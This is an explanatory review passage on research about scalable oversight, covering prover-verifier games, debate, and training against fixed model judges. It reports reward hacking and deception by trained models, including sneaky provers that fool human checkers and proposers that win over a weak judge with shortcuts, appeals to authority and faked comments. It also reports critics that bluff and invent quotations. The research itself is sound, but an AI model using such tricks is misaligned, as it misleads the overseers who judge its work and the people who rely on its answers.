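Wen and colleagues' models learned to satisfy stand-ins for human judges and then misled real people, so some of what they learned carried over. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of transfer with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. Both belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

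Each round of training had two steps. First, the verifier learned from an answer key to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions by earlier provers. Then the prover learned to convince that verifier in two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The reward r(v, q) satisfies two conditions:

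r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. The sneaky prover therefore cannot raise its reward by abandoning its role and solving the problem correctly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters sometimes abandoned their role by conceding.

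People then checked solutions under time limits. As training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising because the provers had trained only against small models. The result suggests that a model judge can be a rough guide to which solutions people will find easy to check and which errors they will miss.

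However, a model's resistance to deception is a poor guide to people's. The verifier kept learning from new, correctly labeled deceptive examples and became harder to fool, while people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the same rounds. A study that tested only the verifier would have missed the decline in people's judgment.

Retraining the verifier probably also affected which errors survived. A crude trick would have stopped working once the verifier had seen it labelled as wrong. The remaining flaws became subtler, and GPT-4 rated more of the individual steps in the sneaky solutions as correct in later rounds. Any judge in a hurry could miss a subtle flaw in a calculation. Tricks that exploit a fixed automatic judge may transfer less well to other judges. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarising system that scored highly on an automatic measure even though people could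 barely read its text.

A prover trained only for correctness solved more problems than one also trained to be checkable, but people found its solutions harder to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy from checkability training a "legibility tax". They needed an answer key throughout, so the method does not directly apply to questions that nobody can answer yet.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested transfer in debate without training. In debates about four detective stories, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses: attachment to first impressions, failure to notice fallacies, respect for technical language, and a preference for length. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one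 of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it.

They then showed the debates to 369 people, each of whom judged one. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the effect of switching the manipulation from one side to its opponent, which changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The manipulation helped the side that used it whether that side was right or wrong.

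These results show that manipulations that work on some models can also work on people, but not that a model's reaction predicts a person's. To test that, Liu and colleagues would also have had to show people the rewritten debates that failed to sway the models. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The largest estimate was 11.1 points for length (p = 0.052 before correction for multiple tests), but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so any effect may not be due to length alone.

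Recognising the manipulation may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people judged which side was manipulated after giving their verdict, and they may be less willing to call a side biased when they have just agreed with it.

### Training against a fixed model judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves on QuALITY questions. They defended the wrong answer half the time. The training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. The model judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, whereas an earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan had produced no significant increase.

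That experiment measured whether trained debaters help a judge. A developer also needs to know whether the judge's verdicts teach a model to give better answers. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported a test of this at Google DeepMind, using difficult competition mathematics. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

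In the simplest condition, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the share against, so six favourable votes gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Unlike Elasky and colleagues' critics, this critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right.

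The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers directly. That condition gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

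With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so the proposer was getting better at convincing the judge and worse at mathematics. With a critic, the reward rose less and accuracy held. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

To follow the judge's performance during training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects, then

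MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The next table uses invented counts for 100 solutions, 60 of them correct, to show why the reward can mislead a developer.

| | Early in training | After the proposer learns to exploit the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
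| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The reward rises by more than a third, although the solutions are no better. In the real experiment, MCC fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

Without a critic, the proposer often used crude methods, such as relying on unjustified shortcuts, asserting authority, and writing comments as if they came from another participant. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Although the judge never changed, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it examined the mathematics less carefully. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop the same range of tricks.

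The 2-point gain at the peak is modest, and the stated 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The greater benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed high. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when a model has reached its peak, so can't stop training there. Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so the debate model had received less training at the same number of steps. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak, and matches between earlier and later versions suggested that neither role improved much after about 40% of the steps.

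Another experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. Gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than gains in mathematical ability did. A likely reason is that the judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, while each problem may need different mathematics. Training on a few exploitable problems could therefore teach a model to exploit the judge on others.

### Weaker judges and stronger incentives

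The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The proposer then learned to exploit it faster. A critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With both, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critic alone. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the standard judge, probably because the critic already kept its verdicts accurate.

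This result supports debate as a way to compensate for a weak judge, but the arguments got worse. The critic often bluffed, invented quotations, and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer answered with emphatic and accusatory language. Neither side argued honestly, but the exchange was still useful because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the proposer's reply.

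Instructions to be honest or dishonest had little effect compared with the reward, and training could override either kind, depending on what the judge rewarded. The researchers told some critics to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and they ended up behaving like critics told to argue against the solution. In separate runs, a proposer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

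### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate protected the judge from the proposer only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge now made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct solutions because of the attacks. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

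The critic sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer must prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces the critic's advantage but also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless some restriction prevents it, so debate's success here depends partly on adjustments that a developer might not know how to make on another task.

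Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems at about the same time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their proposer became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse. The DeepMind researchers suggest that the difference in task difficulty matters. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and they had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

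The two experiments also measure success differently. Members of the DeepMind team explain in a blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, after training, they would keep only the proposer's first solution from the debate. They can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as it pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. By that standard, Wells and colleagues' training worked, although the judge became less reliable. Someone who wants to use the debate itself to reach a verdict could not accept that outcome.

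A further test suggests that teaching a critic to help the judge is harder than teaching it to win. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic that knows the right answer may therefore still fail to convince a weak judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked, or the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment.

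Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, the proposer learned to exploit it faster, since the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic, which suggests that a critic must adapt as the proposer finds new tricks.

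### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains one persuader against people and another against models on the same task, then tests both persuaders on both kinds of judge. The table shows which combinations the experiments cover.

| Source of reward in training | Tested on people | Tested on models |
|---|---|---|
| People directly | No | No |
| Stand-ins for human raters | Wen and colleagues | Only the stand-ins' own scores |
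| A model that keeps learning | Kirchner and colleagues | Kirchner and colleagues |
| A fixed model judge | No | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*; Wells and colleagues |

The rows also differ in task, persuader and amount of training, so we cannot compare their results to tell which kind of judge is easier to exploit. Wen and colleagues' persuaders raised people's acceptance of wrong answers to questions about a story by about 24 points, but there is no comparable figure for a model judge reading the same answers. The researchers in these studies did not ask people to judge the solutions that fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

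The time needed for human judging is one obstacle to filling the first row. If a training run needed 50,000 verdicts and each took three minutes, people would spend 2,500 hours judging. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. An experimenter could train a stand-in judge on fewer human verdicts and update it as the persuader changes, but the persuader might then learn to exploit the stand-in's errors.

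Training a persuader against a fixed model judge and then having people judge it is untested, but it may be the most relevant combination in practice. The DeepMind team expects current models to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. Those people would be auditing persuaders already trained against a model. Kirchner and colleagues give some reason to expect that the persuaders' subtler errors would get past people too, but it is unknown whether their cruder tricks would.
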